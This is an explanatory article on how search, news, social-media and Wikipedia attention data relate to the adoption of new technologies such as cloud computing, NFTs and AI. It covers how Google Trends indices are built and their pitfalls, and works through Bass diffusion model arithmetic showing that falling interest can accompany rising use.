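# Do search, news and social-media trends predict the adoption of new technologies?

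## What counts as attention and what counts as adoption

Google searches for "cloud computing" (renting computing power and software over the internet) peaked in early 2011, years before most firms used it. Searches for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), tradable ownership records on a shared digital ledger, peaked in January 2022, and trading in them collapsed that year.

Both search peaks come from Google Trends, a Google service that scores how often people search for something. Shoaib and Das's *Pouring Cloud Virtualization Security Inside Out* (2014) reproduces the cloud chart. The share of EU firms that pay for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services*, 2026) to 53% in 2025 (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026). Searches for NFTs had fallen by more than half by March (World Economic Forum, *Google Trends highlights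 the dramatic drop off in NFT searches*, 2022), and NFT sales were about $4.9 billion in January 2022 and $565 million for most of December (CoinGape, *Interest in NFTs rekindles after disastrous year suggests Google Trends*, 2022).

Falling search interest was a poor guide to the adoption of cloud computing and a good one to that of NFTs. Investors, journalists and managers still use search trends to judge how fast a technology is spreading, which assumes a link between attention and adoption, two quantities that are measured differently. Attention data are counts or indices of searches, news items, posts or page views about a subject. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology, under a stated definition of use and over a stated period. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use it, in hours, spending or number of requests. Diffusion is the spread of a technology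 through a population over time. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe it as the sum of many separate decisions in which people or firms weigh an uncertain benefit against the cost of changing.

### What attention data record

In *The Future of Prediction*, Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015) treat a search as a sign of intention, because somebody who looks up a product may be planning to buy it and has no reason to bluff, as a negotiator or a survey respondent might. They also point out that a rise in housing searches may come from buyers or from owners checking what comparable homes sell for before they list their own, and those two groups push prices in opposite directions. Searches about a technology mix motives too. A search for "NFT" could come from a buyer, a student with an essay due, or somebody who heard the word on the radio and never thought of it again.

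Search interest in a social network includes some use of that network, because some people type a service's name into a search engine to reach its site. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) cites research in which these navigational searches made up over 25% of all queries. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, describes the data in its methodological note *Google Trends Data* as a measure of "public interest in a topic", which is about as much as a search count supports by itself.

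News counts reflect what editors and reporters choose to cover, which depends partly on the announcements they receive from firms and researchers. A product launch can double the count in a week without any change in what readers do.

People choose whether to post about a technology, and some who do have something to sell. *Anatomy of a Digital Bubble* (2025) compared Reddit submissions mentioning Decentraland, a virtual world where people traded plots of land, with Google searches for the same word from 2019 to 2022. The correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the posts followed wider interest fairly well. But the paper attributes a large jump in submissions in October 2021 to bot-like posts recommending Decentraland-related assets as an investment. In the raw count, that jump would have looked like public enthusiasm.

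Page views, usually of Wikipedia articles, reflect readers who want an explanation, so they are less interchangeable with searches than they look. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (2026) tracked both for cryptocurrency. In the 2021 market cycle, Wikipedia views peaked on 8 February and Google searches on 20 May, more than three months later. Over three cycles, the peak in daily Wikipedia views fell from 231,000 to 38,000 to 13,000, a drop of about 94%, while the peak in the Google index fell from 62 to 48 to 39, a drop of 37%. The measured decline in attention to cryptocurrency therefore depends on which series is used. One plausible reason for the difference is that people need an encyclopedia's explanation of Bitcoin only once.

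### Several meanings of adoption

An adoption rate means little without a definition of who counts, what they must have done and how recently, even though adoption seems more clear-cut than attention.

The loosest test of adoption is whether a person has ever used a technology. In the six countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 61% of people had at some time used a standalone generative AI system such as ChatGPT, and 34% used one weekly. In a fixed group of people, the share who have ever used a technology cannot fall, but the share who used it in the past week or month can. If people try a technology and then drop it, the "ever used" figure will therefore overstate current use for years.

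Paying for a technology is a stricter test of adoption than using it. In Latvia, 51.9% of firms used cloud services in 2025 but only 44.1% used paid ones, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *The use of paid cloud computing services is increasing in Latvian enterprises*. Eurostat found that 85% of the EU firms that buy cloud services use them to host email, and a firm that buys nothing else counts as an adopter just as much as one that has closed its own server rooms. Such firms differ in intensity of use, which can change separately from the number of users. Artnet News' *OpenSea, One of the Top NFT Platforms, Has Seen Trading Volume Fall* (2022) reported that daily users of OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, roughly halved between January and August 2022 while the value traded fell by more than 90%, by one tracker's count, though OpenSea disputed the tracker's method.

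Use in production is narrower still, as the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use shows. From September 2023 the Bureau asked a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". By late 2025 about 10% said yes. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the rate rose to 17% almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had left out, rather than to a sudden rise in AI use. No other explanation seems likely over so short a period.

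The table shows that change alongside other measures of AI use at work in the United States, all from late 2025 or the turn of the year. Most come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. The employment-weighted Census figure, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

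| Definition of adoption | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms using AI in any business function | about 18% | Allen |
| The same question, with firms weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI for work at all | 41% | Allen |
| Workers using generative AI for work every day | 12% | Allen |
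| Share of workers at firms whose executives report AI use | 78% | Allen |

None of these figures is an error. Most American firms are tiny (about 57% have fewer than five employees), while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and use AI most, so the share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of workers employed at such firms. Allen thinks firm size drives a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which suggests that firm size explains less of the gap than one might suppose. The rest presumably comes from how the surveys word the question and who answers it. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may feel some pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

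The problem is older than AI. Hall and Khan cite a study that found 70% of American households used some form of electronic banking in 1995. For most, this meant receiving wages by direct deposit; only a small fraction paid bills electronically.

### New adopters and the total so far

Plot the share of a population that has taken up a successful technology against time and the line usually looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off as the people likely to want the thing run out. Hall and Khan give two standard explanations. In one, people value the technology differently and its cost stays level or falls; each person adopts once the value to them exceeds the cost, and since most people's valuations cluster around the middle, most adoptions do too. In the other, people learn of the technology from those who already have it, as they would catch a cold,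 so that each new user speeds up the spread until few non-users remain. (The marketing scholar Frank Bass put a version of this into equations in 1969.)

The slow start of the S-curve needs explaining. If every non-user had the same fixed chance of starting each month, say one in ten, then 10% of the population would adopt in the first month, 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third. Adoption would be fastest at the start, so the curve would not be S-shaped.

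The total number of adopters so far and the number of new adopters in a period are different quantities, and much confusion about attention data comes from mixing them up. Suppose that, out of a hundred firms, 2, 6, 14, 22, 16, 8 and 2 start to use some new software in seven successive years. The running total is 2, 8, 22, 44, 60, 68 and 70. After the fourth year the number of new adopters falls every year, which on a chart looks like a fad ending, but the total climbs from 44 to 70. The other thirty firms never adopt, since an S-curve can level off below 100%. Search volume should resemble the yearly number of new adopters if people search once, around the time they adopt, and the running total if they search repeatedly as they use the technology.

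The S-curve also assumes that adopters keep using the technology. Hall and Khan regard this as the normal case, since a firm that has paid for machines and training has little reason to go back. The assumption fits machine tools better than it fits an app that a person can delete in a second, or a token that its owner can sell.

### Signals that lead, coincide or lag

A leading signal moves before the quantity it is meant to track. Wu and Brynjolfsson found that American searches for estate agents rose ahead of house sales. A coincident signal moves at the same time. For example, NFT searches and NFT sales both peaked in January 2022. A lagging signal moves afterwards. Searches for home appliances rose about six months after house sales did, because people who buy a house need appliances for it.

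The appliance example also makes plain that leading and lagging describe a pair of series. Searches for fridges lag house sales, and they may very well lead sales of fridges. Nor does a lead seen once have to hold the next time. For Bitcoin, *Thought Viruses and Asset Prices* (2018) found that the price peaked in mid-December 2017, just before searches did. In 2021, by contrast, *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* has searches peaking 172 days before the cryptocurrency market, and across its whole weekly data it finds no evidence that attention consistently leads. (A price is not a rate of adoption either, though people often treat it as one.)

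A coincident signal can still be useful if it arrives sooner than the official number. Nowcasting means estimating a present value before the official figure is published, rather than forecasting a future one. Varian and Choi (2009), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, gave the example of car sales. Searches for cars in the first weeks of March may help estimate March sales, whose official figure comes out only in mid-April.

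Attention and adoption may also rise and fall together without either driving the other, because a third factor, called a common cause, moves both. For example, a jump in a cryptocurrency's price can bring in curious searchers and new buyers in the same week. The two series will match closely as long as the price is moving them, but they may diverge when something else does, such as a scandal that increases searches and deters buyers.

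### Will it spread, how far, and where

People put three different questions to attention data, often without noticing which one they are asking.

It is hard to predict how far a technology will spread because, in its first years, an S-curve that will level off at 10% of a population can look much like one that will level off at 90%. Attention data also have to be compared with baseline forecasts made from past adoption alone, and with surveys that ask potential adopters about their plans. The Census Bureau's survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. About 9% said yes at the start of 2025, and Allen notes that by the end of June actual use was in line with that. This is only one half-year and one technology, but search data would have to predict adoption better than this to be worth using.

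A Google Trends score does not show on its own how far a technology has spread. The score runs from 0 to 100, and 100 marks the highest point in whatever period and place the user selected. That peak could come when 5% of firms use the technology or when 80% do. To link the score to an adoption rate, someone has to run at least one survey, which involves all the choices of definition in the table above.

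Measuring where a technology is spreading requires comparing places, industries and kinds of firm. In 2025 the share of firms that used AI ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat. Search data are available by country and often by region, but when each country's series has its own peak set to 100, a score of 80 in both Denmark and Romania does not mean that search interest is equal. According to *Google Trends Data*, comparisons between countries are not valid on the OECD.AI chart that uses this scaling. A Google Trends series also does not separate searches made at large companies from those made at small ones, although AI use differs by firm size. In the United States, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the first months of 2026, against 17% to 20% of all firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI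 Users* (2026).

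## How search, news and social-media indices are built

Google Trends charts show an index that Google calculates from a sample of searches, not the number of searches. Because of how it is calculated, the index can fall while the number of searches rises, and its past values can change when a new peak occurs. Counts of news stories, posts and page views require less calculation but have their own problems.

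### From searches to a score

Google handles billions of searches a day, too many to process quickly, so Google Trends uses a sample. According to Google's help page, Trends leaves out repeated searches by the same person over a short period, queries with apostrophes or other special characters, and searches made by Google's own products, including the AI features that write answers above the results. Somebody who types a service's name into Google ten times in an afternoon therefore probably counts once, or not much more than once, so Trends will understate how heavily people use a service. The sample also misses questions that people ask a chatbot instead of Google. In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) calls for a comparable public index of what people ask chatbots.

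Google then divides the searches for a query by all searches in the same place and period, which gives the query's share. Finally it divides every share by the highest one on the chart, a step that Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data* describes for journalists. Put together:

score(t) = 100 × [q(t) / Q(t)] / M

Here q(t) is the number of sampled searches for the query in period t, Q(t) is the number of all sampled searches in that place and period, and M is the largest value of q/Q anywhere on the chart. Google rounds the result to a whole number. It shows 0 if there were too few searches to pass an undisclosed privacy threshold, and "<1" if interest passed the threshold but was tiny compared with the peak. It also adds a little random noise to protect privacy, which can produce false spikes on rare queries. The formula is based on Google's descriptions, and nobody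 outside the company can check it against the code. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons report in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that they emailed Google to ask for details of the sampling and got no reply.

Suppose people search for a new gadget 1 million times in one month, out of 100 million total searches, and 1.5 million times the next month, out of 200 million.

| Month | Searches for the gadget | All searches | Share | Score |
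|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 100 million | 1.00% | 100 |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 200 million | 0.75% | 75 |

Searches for the gadget rise by 50%, but its score falls by a quarter because total searches double. The chart would look the same if total searches had stayed at 100 million and searches for the gadget had fallen from 1 million to 750,000.

If a third month has 3.0 million gadget searches out of 200 million, its share of 1.5% becomes the new 100, and the earlier months drop to 67 and 50, though their own shares have not changed. A much larger peak can hide the earlier data entirely. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for psychologists, point out that if one day had a thousand times the searches of any other, all the other days would show as "<1" and the differences among them would vanish. A technology that suddenly becomes famous can lose its early history on the chart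 in this way, including the slow start of the S-curve.

The total in the denominator has also changed in makeup as well as size. In many countries, search data seem to show that interest in science has fallen over twenty years. Moon and Barlev cite another explanation, that the first Google users were more comfortable with computers and keener on science and technology than the average person, and everybody else arrived later. This change would also lower the share of searches for "cloud computing", even if every early user had stayed just as interested.

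### Repeated draws that disagree

Google Trends draws a new sample of searches each day. According to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), Google's servers store results for 24 hours and reset at midnight UTC. The same query therefore returns the same numbers throughout a UTC day but different numbers the next day, even for weeks long past.

Google Trends can return very different series for the same search term, country and period. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded the series for "GDP growth" from January 2009 to January 2019 several times each for Brazil and the United States. The correlations between three Brazilian samples ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, and those between three American samples from 0.52 to 0.66. One of the Brazilian samples peaked on a different date from the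 other two.

Their remedy is to download many samples and average them. Two averages of seven samples each had a correlation of 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. These results are roughly what the standard formula for averages predicts if the differences between samples are random. When single samples correlate at about 0.55, it gives a correlation of about 0.9 for groups of seven. Averaging does not remove errors that every sample shares, such as those caused by a word with two meanings.

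Relying on a single sample can also make a forecast less accurate. Medeiros and Pires used searches related to Covid-19 to nowcast cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020, once with each of eight samples and once with the average of all eight. For new cases, the typical error was 51% higher with the worst sample than with the average, and no single sample beat the average. For deaths, the best single sample did slightly better than the average. These searches were very popular that year, so this should have been an easy case.

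Moon and Barlev tested what makes a series reliable by running the same queries on six different days. They compared a rare search (the words "I'm sad") with a broad one (everything Google groups under sadness), the whole United States with single states, and daily with weekly data. Rare searches, small populations and short periods all gave less reliable results, and the number of zeros in a series was the best warning sign. They measured agreement between the six days' results with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical results and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.95 for series with no zeros, 0.73 for those with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for those with more than half zeros.

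Zeros in Google Trends cause problems because they are missing values, reported when searches fall below a privacy threshold. The sample changes daily, so the same week may be just below the threshold in one day's sample and just above it in the next. Because the highest remaining week always scores 100, the index can swing widely while actual interest barely changes. Searches for a new technology in a small country are near this threshold, so an early burst of interest there is weak evidence until it appears in several samples.

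Franzén repeated one uncommon query, got very different answers, and concluded in 2023 that scholars should avoid Google Trends altogether. Moon and Barlev think the query was too rare, and their own data support this, since popular queries gave fairly consistent results across the six days. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social-science studies that used Google Trends data, all published by 2021, and found that the large majority did not consider whether another sample would have given the same result.

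### Terms, topics and words with two meanings

Google Trends accepts a query as a search term or as a topic. A search term covers only the words the user enters. Entering *world cup* finds every search that contains both words, in any order. Quotation marks fix the order, a plus sign means "or", and a minus sign excludes a word. The user knows which searches are counted, but the data leave out synonyms, most misspellings and other languages.

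A topic is a group of searches that Google assembles around one concept, including synonyms, misspellings and translations. Topics can separate Apple the company from apple the fruit, which no search term can do reliably. However, Google does not publish which searches it includes in a topic, and Moon and Barlev found several topics with errors. The Weather topic seemed to leave out the Spanish words for weather, so no Spanish-speaking country except Spain had a score. The topic for psychological stress fell worldwide around the end of 2016 and recovered about two years later, while searches for the words "stress" and "stressed" showed no such change.

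In one example, Moon and Barlev examined another group's ranking of 100 animals by search interest, in which the lion came first. They noticed a spike in searches for the lion on 21 July 2011, the day after Apple released a Mac operating system called Lion. In the data from before that summer, the tiger came first.

This sort of mix-up is common with the names of technologies. When OECD.AI compiled lists of topics related to AI, it had to delete Adobe Illustrator, which shares the initials. It also deleted neuro-linguistic programming, which shares "NLP" with natural language processing, as *Google Trends Data* explains. Claude is a first name and Gemini is a star sign, so people were searching for both words on Google long before the AI models existed. Anyone charting interest in the models has to subtract the unrelated searches or rely on Google Trends' topic for each model to exclude them.

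A series that has passed a test can still fail later. In Britain, searches on the topic of boredom once had a correlation of 0.85 with the answers to a regular survey. On 5 June 2023 they jumped to more than ten standard deviations above their mean because "ennui" was that day's answer in Wordle, the *New York Times* word puzzle. An earlier spike, in March 2020, reflected real boredom, since it came with the first Covid-19 lockdown and the survey moved as well. Without the survey, a researcher could have told the two spikes apart only by checking the related searches that Google lists beside the chart.

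### Long series and changes of method

Google Trends goes back to 2004. Google gives daily scores for time windows of up to 270 days, weekly scores for up to five years and monthly scores beyond that, so researchers who want weekly data for longer than five years have to splice several windows together.

Moon and Barlev put searches about depression in Egypt from 2011 to 2023 on a single scale, using three five-year windows that each shared a year with the next. Because each window is scaled so that its own peak is 100, the same weeks of 2015 had different scores in the first and second windows. They divided the second window's scores for those weeks by the first's and multiplied the whole first window by the ratio, about 0.56. The second and third windows contained the same peak, on 1 December 2019, so their scores already matched.

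One shared week would be enough to find the ratio if scores weren't rounded, but rounding makes low scores nearly useless. A 1 and a 2 may stand for 0.6 and 2.4, a fourfold difference, or for 1.4 and 1.6, which are almost the same. Moon and Barlev therefore used a full year of overlap and gave higher scores more weight. If almost nobody searched for a technology in its early years, the overlap may consist of ones and twos, and the splice will then be little better than a guess.

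Changes in Google's method are harder to correct for. Trends charts carry notes at the start of 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2022, among other dates, and those for 2016 and 2022 read only "an improvement to our data collection system". *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* cites a report that the 2022 change raised search volumes. Searches for NFTs peaked in the same month, January 2022. NFT sales peaked then too, so the change is unlikely to have created the search peak, but it could account for part of the rise in searches from December 2021. Forecasters have also had to deal with an abrupt jump in searches for Facebook in 2012, which matches none of these four dates.

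Google may also revise past data. Researchers reported in 2019 that several searches, including "pregnancy", had jumped sharply at the start of 2011. When Moon and Barlev ran the same queries some years later, the jumps were gone. They also saw nearly every term they tried spike or collapse worldwide on 30 October 2023, but this disappeared from the data within days. A Trends chart in an old paper, such as the 2014 one on cloud computing, therefore shows what Google displayed at the time, and a new query for the same years may give different results.

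### What Google offers researchers

Most people use the Explore page of the Google Trends website, which Google redesigned in January 2026. The new page lets users compare up to eight terms, up from five, and shows twice as many rising queries (Kalush, 2026, *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini*). A side panel uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to suggest terms for a subject. In September, Google added a category filter (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category*).

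The side panel saves time, but Google calls it experimental and warns that it may be inaccurate. Choosing terms is also the step where a study of search data can most easily go wrong. Hölzl and colleagues warn that people who try many terms and keep the ones that fit best will find spurious correlations. An AI-generated list makes it quick to try many terms but provides no basis for choosing among them.

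The more important change for research is the programming interface, or API, which lets software request data directly. Google (2025) announced it in July 2025 as an early test version for a small number of applicants. It provides data for the last 1,800 days, up to two days ago, by day, week, month or year, and by country and region. It does not rescale scores to a peak of 100 with every request, so a researcher can add a new month to an old series or compare dozens of terms without splicing. The scores are still relative, not search counts.

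In December 2026, a window of 1,800 days reaches back to about the start of 2022, so it includes the launch of ChatGPT but misses all of the early history of cloud computing and most of Bitcoin's history. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, reports that people still had to apply to use the interface in August 2026. Researchers also have to apply to use an older official interface, and they may not share its data, so others cannot easily check their work. For years many people avoided these restrictions by using pytrends, a free unofficial program, but its maintainers archived it in April 2025.

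Google does publish approximate counts in one place, its Trending Now page, which lists searches running well above the level Google predicted. The counts are given in broad bands such as "500+" or "50K+", and the page keeps only seven days of history. For *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved the page every day for over a year and collected 7.6 million surges from 125 countries. Half of the surges lasted 3.3 hours or less. These data are useful for studying football matches and breaking news, but a technology that gains users steadily for ten years might never appear on the page, because Google's prediction would rise along with it.

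### News counts

A count of news stories depends on which outlets it covers. Commercial archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis hold publications that have licensed their text to them, while GDELT, a free project, collects online news from around the world. The list of outlets also grows over time. If an archive adds several hundred technology sites in one year, its count of stories about blockchain will rise even if reporters are writing no more about it than before.

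Researchers usually correct for changes in the size of a news archive by dividing the number of stories about a technology by the total number of stories, much as Google does with searches. As with Google's index, a technology's share can then fall while the number of stories about it rises, for example in the year of an election or a war. Ambiguous words also affect news counts, although a whole article gives a computer more context to work out their meaning than a two-word search does.

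Google Trends largely avoids duplicates by removing repeated searches, but news indices have to deal with copied stories. When two hundred websites carry the same Reuters report, an index may count it two hundred times or once, depending on whether the analyst removes copies. Either choice is defensible, since counting every copy is closer to what readers came across and counting the report once is closer to how much reporting took place. Partial copies are harder to handle. If a local paper cuts three paragraphs and changes the headline, software has to classify the result as a copy or a new story.

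The most distinctive flaw of news data is that editors prefer stories about what is new or has gone wrong. A local paper may report that a hospital has installed a new computer system, but it will not report that the hospital is using it without trouble five years later. Story counts therefore track events around a technology better than the number of people using it.

News coverage also prompts searches. Moon and Barlev attribute part of the decline of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches, to searches by healthy people who had heard about the flu in the news. So when news counts and search scores rise together, the search scores may add very little evidence to the news counts.

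### Posts on social media

Platforms have been restricting the access that researchers need to count posts. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users the same year. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A series that relies on one of these sources can stop suddenly or resume on different terms. Google's changes of method have a similar effect, though the public can still use the Trends website. The EU's Digital Services Act may help, because it lets researchers request internal data from large platforms under certain conditions. When Marsh and colleagues made a similar request to three AI companies in 2024, the provision was not yet fully in force and they had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

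Bots and paid promotion distort counts of posts far more than counts of searches, as the bot-like posts about Decentraland show. Google filters out most automated searches and removes repeated searches by the same person, whereas ten thousand posts in a raw count may come from ten thousand people or from twenty very active accounts. Counting accounts instead of posts helps with enthusiasts who post all day, but not with a seller who runs hundreds of accounts or celebrities who are paid to praise a token and don't disclose it. Platforms also delete fake accounts, usually some time afterwards, so a count of 2021 posts collected today will be smaller than one collected in 2021. This makes old booms look milder than they were.

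People who post on social media are less representative of the population than people who search on Google. Google's users come close to a representative sample in rich countries, but less so in countries where many people are offline or prefer another search engine. Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. People who work in technology or invest in it have more reason than most to post about it, so even a large number of posts about a new tool may come entirely from the people who build and sell it.

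### Wikipedia page views

Of the sources here, Wikipedia page views are the easiest to inspect. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the daily number of views of every article. It does not sample or rescale these counts, so repeated downloads should give the same figures, and users can calculate an article's share of all views if needed. Each article also covers one subject, which removes most of the ambiguity found in search terms. For example, Apple the company and apple the fruit have separate pages.

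The drawbacks of Wikipedia page views are mostly practical. Wikipedia counts views by language edition, so English-language readers in Nigeria and Britain are counted together, and the ordinary article figures do not show where a technology is attracting interest. Volunteers write an article only once a subject seems important enough, so the series for a new technology may start late. If they later rename the article, its views can be split between two titles, and an analyst who looks up only the new one will miss the earlier views. The current series starts in 2015, and older figures are hard to join to it because Wikipedia treated mobile readers and automated visits differently then.

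The Wikimedia Foundation tries to separate human readers from software that copies pages, but it still sometimes has to correct its figures. In October 2025 it announced that much of the unusually heavy traffic of the previous May and June had come from bots disguised as people. After the correction, human views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, a fall the Foundation linked partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. Interest in a technology's article should therefore be measured as a share of all Wikipedia views, since an article whose views fell 8% in those months would have kept the same share.

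## Why interest can fall while use keeps rising

Even if Google published exact search counts, a fall in searches could mean either that people were giving up a technology or that most of those who wanted it already had it. To tell which, we need to know why people search.

### Reasons for searching

*A taxonomy of web search*, Broder's study of AltaVista, a search engine popular before Google, introduced the standard classification of searches. People make navigational searches to reach a particular site, informational ones to find something out, and transactional ones to do something online, such as shopping or downloading a file. In a 2001 pop-up survey, which only about one user in ten answered, 24.5% of 3,190 respondents wanted a specific site they already had in mind. Broder also sorted 400 searches from AltaVista's log and classified 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30%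 as transactional.

These shares are uncertain. *The retrieval effectiveness of search engines on navigational queries* (2015) compares them with a 2004 study that counted only 11% to 15% of searches as navigational, mainly because it defined the classes differently. Broder called inferring a person's intent from a query "usually a wild guess". *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives the example of "coca cola", which someone might type to check the company's share price, visit its site or buy a drink.

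Researchers still use Broder's three classes of search. The dataset *ORCAS-I* (2022), for example, keeps them and adds a subclass of searches for a specific fact. But the informational class is too broad for studying adoption, because it groups people who have just heard of a product with users whose copy has stopped working and investors who will never open it. Five reasons for searching are more useful here. The examples are searches people might make about Zoom, the video-calling service.

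| Reason for searching | Example | Stage | What the number of searches should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn what it is | what is zoom | Before adoption, if the person adopts at all | New adopters, plus the merely curious |
| To choose and buy it | zoom or teams price | Shortly before adoption | New adopters |
| To reach it | zoom login | After adoption, again and again | Everybody who uses it now |
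| To solve a problem with it | zoom no sound | After adoption, probably most often in the first weeks | Current users, especially recent ones |
| To follow its price or news | zoom share price | Any time | Events, whoever is using it |

People can adopt a free app within an afternoon of learning about it, while a hospital can take two years to adopt a records system. Searches to learn about a technology may therefore come long before adoption or only shortly before it. People also go through the choosing stage again when they replace what they bought.

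### The Bass model

The S-curve of total adoption and the hump of new adoption are two views of one process, and the Bass model makes it possible to calculate how far apart they get. Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven household goods. It covers only the first time each person buys. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) the rate at which new ones are adopting. Then

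f(t) = (p + qF(t)) × (1 − F(t))

The second bracket is the share of people who have yet to adopt, and the first is the rate at which they do. That rate has a constant part, p, for outside influences such as advertising, and a part, qF, that grows with the number of existing adopters, for imitation and word of mouth. If p is larger than q, new adoption is highest at launch and then falls. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn associate this pattern with blockbuster films in *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students. If q is larger, new adoption rises to a peak before falling.

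The peak takes two steps to find. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f = p + (q − p)F − qF²

which is a quadratic in F, with its highest point at F = (q − p)/2q. To turn that share into a date one needs the formula for F over time, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give as

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting this equal to (q − p)/2q and simplifying leaves e^(−(p+q)t) = p/q, so the peak comes at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q).

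Since (q − p)/2q is always less than a half, the number of new adopters in this model peaks and starts to fall before half of the eventual adopters have adopted.

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, ordinary values for consumer goods, new adoption peaks after 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted. The values vary a good deal; *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications to relate them to product type, country and estimation method.

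| Year | Share who have adopted | New adoption (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 67 |
| 6.2 | 46% | 100 |
| 9 | 74% | 73 |
| 12 | 91% | 31 |
| 15 | 97% | 10 |

If people search for the product once, when they adopt it, and total Google searches stay level, the last column is the Google Trends chart. The index falls by more than two-thirds between its peak and year 12, while the share of people who have adopted rises from 46% to 91%. The index is also 67 at two different points, with 15% adopted on the way up and 77% on the way down.

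The pattern is the same with other values, though the peak shifts. Lilien and colleagues use p = 0.1 and q = 0.41 to forecast sales of a room temperature control unit. By the formulas above, new adoption would peak after 2.8 years, with 38% adopted.

Langrené and colleagues describe a 2019 version of the model that also subtracts people who give the product up. If enough people do, the number of current users can fall too, so a falling index may reflect a real decline in use.

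### Adding searches by existing users

Few products get exactly one search from each adopter. What follows is arithmetic on the Bass curve, an illustration and not a published finding. Let attention be

A(t) = a·f(t) + b·F(t)

where a is the number of searches that each person makes around the time of adopting, and b is the number that each existing user makes per year, to reach the product or to fix it. Only the ratio b/a affects the shape of the chart, because Google Trends rescales the peak to 100 anyway.

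The index peaks when the decline in searches by new adopters exactly cancels the growth in searches by users. The slope of F is f, and the slope of f is (q − p − 2qF)·f, so the two cancel when

F = (q − p + b/a)/2q

When b = 0, the peak comes at 46% adoption, as before. As b increases, the peak comes later, at a higher share of adopters. When b/a reaches p + q, the formula gives F = 100%, which the curve approaches but never reaches, so at that ratio or above, the index has no peak. The table again uses p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and assumes each person makes 20 searches around the time of adoption.

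| Searches per existing user per year | Year of peak | Share adopted at the peak | Score in year 12 | Score in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 46% | 31 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 59% | 77 | 61 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 72% | 94 | 87 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 86% | just under 100 | 97 |
| 9 | never | – | still rising | 100 |

The result is very sensitive to b. Adoption is the same in every row, but the index collapses when b is low and never falls once b passes 8.2 searches per user a year, which is less than one a month. Google Trends drops repeated searches by the same person within a short period, but eight searches spread over a year should all count.

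Also, b need not stay constant. Users who install an app or save a bookmark stop typing the name into Google, so the index would fall even if nobody stopped using the technology.

Sales forecasters had a similar problem. According to Langrené and colleagues, a 1987 extension of the Bass model allowed for repeat purchases but counted them together with first purchases, which made it hard to track how many people owned the product. A 2001 version separated the two. A company can often do this from its own records, because it may know who has bought before, but Google Trends doesn't publish data that separates a person's first search for a product from later ones.

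### Searches by people who never adopt

Some people search and never adopt. Call their searches c(t), so that

A(t) = a·f(t) + b·F(t) + c(t)

In the same case of two searches a year per user, the product might get into the news in year 2, and curious outsiders might push total searches for it to four times what they would otherwise have been. That burst would be the highest point on the chart and score 100. Searches by adopters and users would still peak in year 7.4, but that peak would score only 62, and year 12 would score 48. The chart would look like a fad that came and went in year 2, even though adoption rose from 9% in year 2 to 91% in year 12.

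No analysis can recover a, b and the burst c(t) from the chart, for two reasons. First, Google's rescaling multiplies all three by the same unknown number, so at best one could learn their proportions. Second, c(t) can have any shape, so for any values of a and b that leave the calculated searches below the chart in every period, some c(t) will make up the difference exactly.

Suppose people hear about a technology from advertisements and from each other, look it up once and forget it, and nobody ever adopts it. If word of it spreads with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, its chart will be identical to that of the product in the first table, even though by year 12 that product has reached 91% of its eventual adopters and the technology has no users.

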